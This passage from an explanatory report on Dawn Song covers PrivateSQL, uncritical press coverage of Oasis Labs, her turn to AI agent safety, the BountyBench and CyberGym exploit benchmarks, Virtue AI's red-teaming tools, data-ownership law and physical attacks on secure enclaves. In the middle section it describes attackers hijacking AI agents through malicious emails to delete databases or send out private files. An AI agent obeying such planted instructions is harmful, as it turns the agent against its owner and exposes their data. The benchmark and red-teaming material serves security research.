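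Song said at ODSC West that researchers had published hundreds of papers on these technologies, but that there had been "very, very little" real-world deployment. Even Google and Apple, which she considered the leaders in differential privacy, had used it only for specialized purposes. The admission also helped her introduce Oasis Labs' next product, PrivateSQL, which was supposed to make differential privacy easy to use.

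SQL is the standard language for querying databases. PrivateSQL sits between an analyst and the database, and works in four steps:

1. The analyst writes an ordinary query.
2. PrivateSQL rewrites it to include a suitable differential privacy mechanism and any other rules the company has set.
3. The existing database runs the new query.
4. PrivateSQL processes the result further if necessary and returns it.

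Suppose an analyst at a taxi company asks how many trips ended at the airport last month. One rider may have taken many of those trips, so noise that hides a single trip would not hide the rider. The rewritten query could count at most 20 trips per rider and add enough noise to hide all 20. With ε = 0.5, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 57, which hardly matters if the true answer is 50,000.

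An audience member asked what would happen if an analyst requested every column, including credit card numbers. Song replied that the tool was meant for statistical queries and that a company could also ban certain columns. She stressed that the analyst didn't need to know anything about differential privacy and the company didn't need to change its database. Someone still has to choose ε. The tool also protects only the queries that go through it, so an engineer with direct access to the database could still look up a customer.

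Song traced the idea to a collaboration with Uber, which had fired employees for misusing their access to riders' data. She said Uber had to choose between locking the data away and risking more abuse, and that PrivateSQL would let its analysts work safely. She did not say how widely Uber used the technology. She also said that Oasis Labs was running pilots with BMW and with unnamed hospitals. Smith reports in *Dawn of a New Age in Data Control*, a 2022 profile for the business magazine CFI.co, that BMW had announced an early-stage project on differential privacy. This is evidence that BMW was interested, but it does not show that BMW used the product in its business.

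Song had learned from the Meta project that designing an algorithm was a small part of the work. Building a system that several universities could run together took many months. Her Berkeley group therefore developed CoLink, software that handles much of the engineering needed to run such computations across organizations. She estimated that it could have cut those months to one or two weeks, though this is a developer's guess about her own software. Her view that most of the work is engineering is plausible, and it helps explain why so many good papers had led to so few products.

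Others have since combined similar tools. Osoba and five co-authors (2026) describe a method for measuring fairness by race among US LinkedIn members. The method uses secure two-party computation, differential privacy and homomorphic encryption, and combines a small survey with estimates based on surnames and addresses.

### What the press checked

Data scientists at ODSC West heard about rewriting database queries. About a month earlier, Song had instead promoted the Oasis blockchain at SmartCon, a blockchain conference in New York. Chainlink Today's *Oasis Labs Founder Dawn Song Outlines Web3 Opportunities Created By Privacy Computing* quotes her saying privacy was "absolutely missing" from blockchains. She hoped Sapphire, a new Oasis product for running Ethereum-style smart contracts on confidential data, would be a "gamechanger". She also said Oasis was the first to propose running contracts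 separately from the process by which the network's computers agree on the record. Chainlink Today printed these claims without asking a competitor or outside expert about them.

CryptoSlate was equally uncritical, calling Oasis the first scalable blockchain platform with privacy without testing the claim. Smith's profile accepted without question Song's account of users regaining control of their data, then moved on to a $235 million fund for projects on the network and a crypto exchange that had traded $323 million in a day. Those figures measure interest in cryptocurrency, not whether patients or Instagram users had gained any control over their data.

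Some coverage of the Meta project came from Oasis Labs itself. BeInCrypto's *Oasis Labs Partners With Meta to Assess Fairness for Its AI Models* (2022) was an advertorial, and CryptoPotato published nearly the same text, labeled as a press release. Silicon Republic was a little more careful, writing that the technology "claims to allow" Meta to collect the data without infringing privacy. Axios' *Meta to study race of Instagram users* (2022) mentioned Meta's poor record on race, including allegations of digital redlining, but did not examine Oasis Labs' system. Axios later corrected the company's name and its account of who could see individual responses.

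Song had a commercial interest in this, since her company was trying to sell PrivateSQL. Her connection to the ROSE token is less direct. People who use Sapphire pay their fees in ROSE, so promoting Sapphire could raise demand for the token. PrivateSQL and the Meta system, as Song and Meta described them, did not need a blockchain, so their success would not have raised demand for ROSE in the same way. CryptoSlate, Chainlink Today and CFI.co did not report whether Song owned any ROSE, but Smith told readers they could buy it on crypto exchanges.

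## The turn to AI safety and the fate of the earlier claims, 2023 to 2026

After 2022, Song's public focus shifted from data ownership to the safety of AI agents, in which a language model takes actions, such as running programs or sending emails, instead of only answering questions. In December 2023, a biography on a Singapore government site still listed "blockchain/web3" among her research interests. A newer biography from the World Economic Forum starts with AI safety and agents and ends with "decentralization technology".

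The shift was partly a return to an older interest. In *Trusting Agentic AI with Dr. Dawn Song*, a December 2025 episode of the Hanselminutes podcast, Song recalled that after another company bought one of her startups, she asked herself what she would do if she retired. She decided she wanted to build intelligent machines, and moved her whole research group into deep learning before it was fashionable.

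Her Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI) now works on both subjects. In *Summit on Decentralization & AI*, its slides for a 2025 event, the center says it wants to "empower a responsible digital economy", a phrase very close to her earlier one. It also runs an online course on AI agents, which had over 25,000 registered learners by the time of its *Agentic AI Summit 2025 Livestream*, and an agent-testing competition with more than $1 million in prizes and resources.

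Song told Hanselminutes that an attacker can turn an agent against its owner, for example by getting a coding agent to delete a database or send out private files, or can use a capable agent to attack other people's systems. The more freedom an agent has to choose its own tools and steps, the more ways there are to attack it. She said people may soon trust agents with their credit card numbers, although nobody really understands how the underlying models work.

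Her earlier tools only partly help with the first danger. Remote attestation would not catch an agent that obeys a malicious email, because the agent is still running the right program. A secure enclave would hide the agent's work from the machine's operator while the agent sent the files to the attacker. Song wants methods that can prove some security properties even for agents. She also hopes each person will have agents that represent them, much like the user-controlled assistant in her 2018 slides.

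Data ownership is much less prominent in this work. ACM ByteCast, which released the same interview, still introduced her as the founder of Oasis Labs, but its summary is about agents. *Towards Building Safe & Secure Agentic AI* (2025), a listener's notes on one of her lectures, lists privacy alongside other AI risks, including scams, bias and loss of control.

### Will AI help attackers or defenders?

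In the November talk *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, Song (2025) predicted that cybersecurity would be one of the biggest areas of AI risk. She described two benchmarks that her group had helped build. One of them, BountyBench, uses 40 real bug bounties, which are rewards that software developers offer for finding flaws. AI agents had to find, exploit and patch the flaws, and they completed enough of these tasks to earn tens of thousands of dollars.

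CyberGym contains more than 1,500 known flaws in nearly 200 widely used open-source programs. An agent succeeds by producing an input that triggers the flaw. With one try at each flaw, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on about 18%, and Sonnet 4.5, released a few months later, succeeded on about 28%. When Anthropic gave it 30 tries at each flaw, Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose to nearly 67%.

If the agents had had a 28% chance of success on each try at every flaw, 30 tries would have been enough for practically all of them. They failed every time on about a third, so the flaws must have differed greatly in difficulty. But an attacker needs only one successful attempt. The agents also found 35 previously unreported flaws, often for a few dollars each, in software that developers had tested automatically for years. Models have improved considerably since then.

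Song concluded that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the near term. Her talk drew on a survey of hundreds of articles that she and colleagues had carried out. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, analyzes the same question. Defenders have to fix every flaw, and fixes can take a long time to install. She cited an estimate of 471 days for the average hospital. Her long-term answer is to have AI write software together with a mathematical proof that it is secure. That would rule out whole classes of flaws, though a proof covers only the properties that someone specified.

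### What she wrote for the World Economic Forum

Song's author page at the World Economic Forum lists a single article, on AI and cybersecurity. In that article, *How we enhance cybersecurity defences before the attackers in an AGI world*, Walden, Chua and Song (2025) warn that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as people, could let attackers run whole campaigns, such as a data breach timed to coincide with disinformation and a disruption to supply chains. They call for better technical understanding among policymakers, higher security standards and more international cooperation.

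The article doesn't mention Oasis Labs, data ownership or paying users for their data. Neither of the Forum's two biographies of Song mentions the company, and no documented talk or session of hers at the Forum was about it.

Walden and colleagues are slightly more hopeful than Song was in her talk a month later. They write that AI systems are often better at defensive tasks such as patching than at developing exploits, and that AI might cut patching time from months to days. The two positions are compatible if getting a hospital to install a patch is harder than writing it.

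### Virtue AI and Meta

In 2024, Song co-founded Virtue AI, which sells security tools for AI models and agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Acquires AI Security Company Virtue AI*, Virtue AI's platform attacks a customer's AI system with more than 100 algorithms to find weaknesses, and protects the system while it runs. Customers pay to make their own AI systems safer, so the business doesn't depend on a data market or a token.

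In June 2026, Meta hired Song and two of her co-founders, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, along with other members of the team. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported that Song and Li would answer to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) gave Song's title as vice president of AI research.

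Meta hired Virtue AI's people but did not buy the company. In August, the cybersecurity firm Fortinet bought Virtue AI for an undisclosed sum that it called immaterial to its business (Tarre, 2026, *Fortinet buys Virtue AI to bolster AI security tools*).

On October 2, Gold (2026) reported in Semafor that Meta was letting go of employees it had hired from the startup Virtue AI. A Meta spokesperson blamed clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". Jeon (2026), summarizing the story for the Korean outlet iNews24, named Song among the June recruits and described her as a Berkeley professor and co-director of RDI, but did not say whether she was among those leaving, so her position at Meta is unclear.

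### Oasis Labs and the Oasis Network today

The Oasis Network is still active and is now promoted largely as infrastructure for AI. In July 2025, the Oasis Protocol Foundation launched Runtime Offchain Logic, or ROFL, on the main network. Developers can run heavy computation, such as training or querying an AI model, in secure enclaves outside the blockchain and use the blockchain to verify it. Ekiden separated computation from the ledger in a similar way in 2018. The foundation markets ROFL as a "Trustless AWS", after Amazon's cloud service, which Oasis Labs had named as a competitor when it launched.

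The first AI projects were small. In a press release carried by The Daily Hodl (2025), the foundation pointed to Zeph, an AI companion app that keeps users' conversations confidential, and WT3, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. The foundation had put $100,000 into WT3, so the project is weak evidence of outside demand. A later project is very close to Song's 2019 vision. Oasis says Flashback Labs is building a system on ROFL for private AI training in which users "own and monetize their data". This describes a plan, and Oasis gives no count of users or payments.

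Much of the network's other activity is financial. Oasis Network Community's *Oasis Dec 2025 Month in Review* reported a new investment arm, its first investment, and a company adopting ROFL for trading.

There is much less public evidence about Oasis Labs, the company, than about the network. The company does not appear to have announced a large deployment of PrivateSQL or a successor to its Instagram survey with Meta. It may still be open, since a private company can serve customers without publicity, but the network's activity is not evidence that it is.

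### Who gets paid for data

AI companies now pay large sums for training data, but mostly to other companies. In 2024, Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year, according to Reuters, and kept the fee. Song objected to this arrangement in 2019, except that the platform now sells the data to AI developers as well as using it for advertising.

Authors have done better because they could rely on copyright. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The payment was for copying, and the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Every book received the same amount regardless of how much it had influenced the model, so nobody needed to calculate a Shapley value.

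A patient usually has no copyright in her blood-test results, so the people in Song's main example can't use this route. Small data markets exist, and some companies pay volunteers for recordings or health information. But nothing like a general income from personal data has appeared.

### Rights without ownership

No major jurisdiction has given people general ownership of their personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people see the data a company holds about them, ask for its deletion in many cases, and take some of it to a competitor. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, adds access to data from connected products such as cars. In 2026, California began letting residents send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers.

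These rights give people some of the control Song wanted, but they work differently from controlled use. Moving data to a competitor creates another copy. Deletion removes a copy only if the company complies, which the person who asked usually can't check. But people can benefit from these rights without selling anything, and the rights don't depend on how much a person's data is worth.

People do own their data in a few narrow cases. Alaska's Genetic Privacy Act, passed in 2004, long before Song's campaign, makes a DNA sample and the results of its analysis the exclusive property of the person tested. Florida has a similar rule for results. In a 2022 policy, China set aside the question of who owns data and separated the rights to hold it, process it, and sell products made from it. The policy is meant to encourage trade in data, and much of the benefit goes to the businesses that hold it.

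When the DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its customers had little control over the sale. In 2025, more than two dozen states sued to stop the company from selling genetic data without each customer's express consent. The court still allowed a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder to buy the business for $305 million. Customers could delete their data but couldn't set terms for its use or charge for it.

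### Privacy tools in AI products

Differential privacy is now routine in some AI products. Google uses it with federated learning to train the models that suggest words on its phone keyboard. Apple uses it to learn which requests to its AI features are popular without learning who made them. Most of these uses are still fairly specialized, a complaint Song made in 2022.

Training a large language model this way still makes it much less accurate. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its ε was at most 2, a far stronger guarantee than the ε of a billion in the best-performing private model of Carlini and colleagues. But Google found that VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee also applies to each training sequence of about a thousand tokens, not to each person,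 so the model could still learn a fact that appears in many sequences. The leading AI companies do not appear to train their flagship chatbots with differential privacy.

Confidential computing has spread faster. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and in 2025 Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google announced Private AI Compute. In each system, a phone checks that a protected server is running approved software before sending it a request, and the company says its staff cannot read the request. Song proposed nearly the same check for patients' records in 2018. These products support her view that hardware protection can be fast enough for ordinary use, but they protect what users ask an AI model and do not pay them for training data. Her 2021 prediction that most computation would run in enclaves within ten years is still far from coming true.

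### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025, academic teams in Europe and the US published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the enclaves in widely used server processors. Between them, the attacks affected both Intel and AMD technology. The researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the enclaves' protections by using cheap equipment on the connection between the processor and its memory. In some cases they recovered the secret keys behind remote attestation. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave, and a patient's app would send her record to that machine even if it checked the signature.

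Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop such physical attacks. That answer is reasonable for a large cloud company, which can guard its buildings and watch its staff, but less reassuring for a public blockchain, where the operator may be a stranger who keeps the server at home. Song had listed untrusted machine owners among the threats in her 2018 slides.

Oasis said that Battering RAM and WireTap had not affected its network, because its confidential contracts and the system that holds their keys run on an older version of Intel's enclaves, which encrypts memory differently. It added that operators who want to hold keys must stake a large amount of ROSE and get the network's approval, and that it regularly changes some keys, which limits what someone could read with a stolen key.

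The last two measures are sensible because they assume that an enclave may fail, though they also mean that users rely on the honesty of approved operators as well as on the chip. Relying on older hardware is a weaker defense in the long run because developers who want to run large AI models need newer machines. ROFL also supports TDX, Intel's newer technology for protecting whole virtual machines, and TEE.fail worked against TDX.
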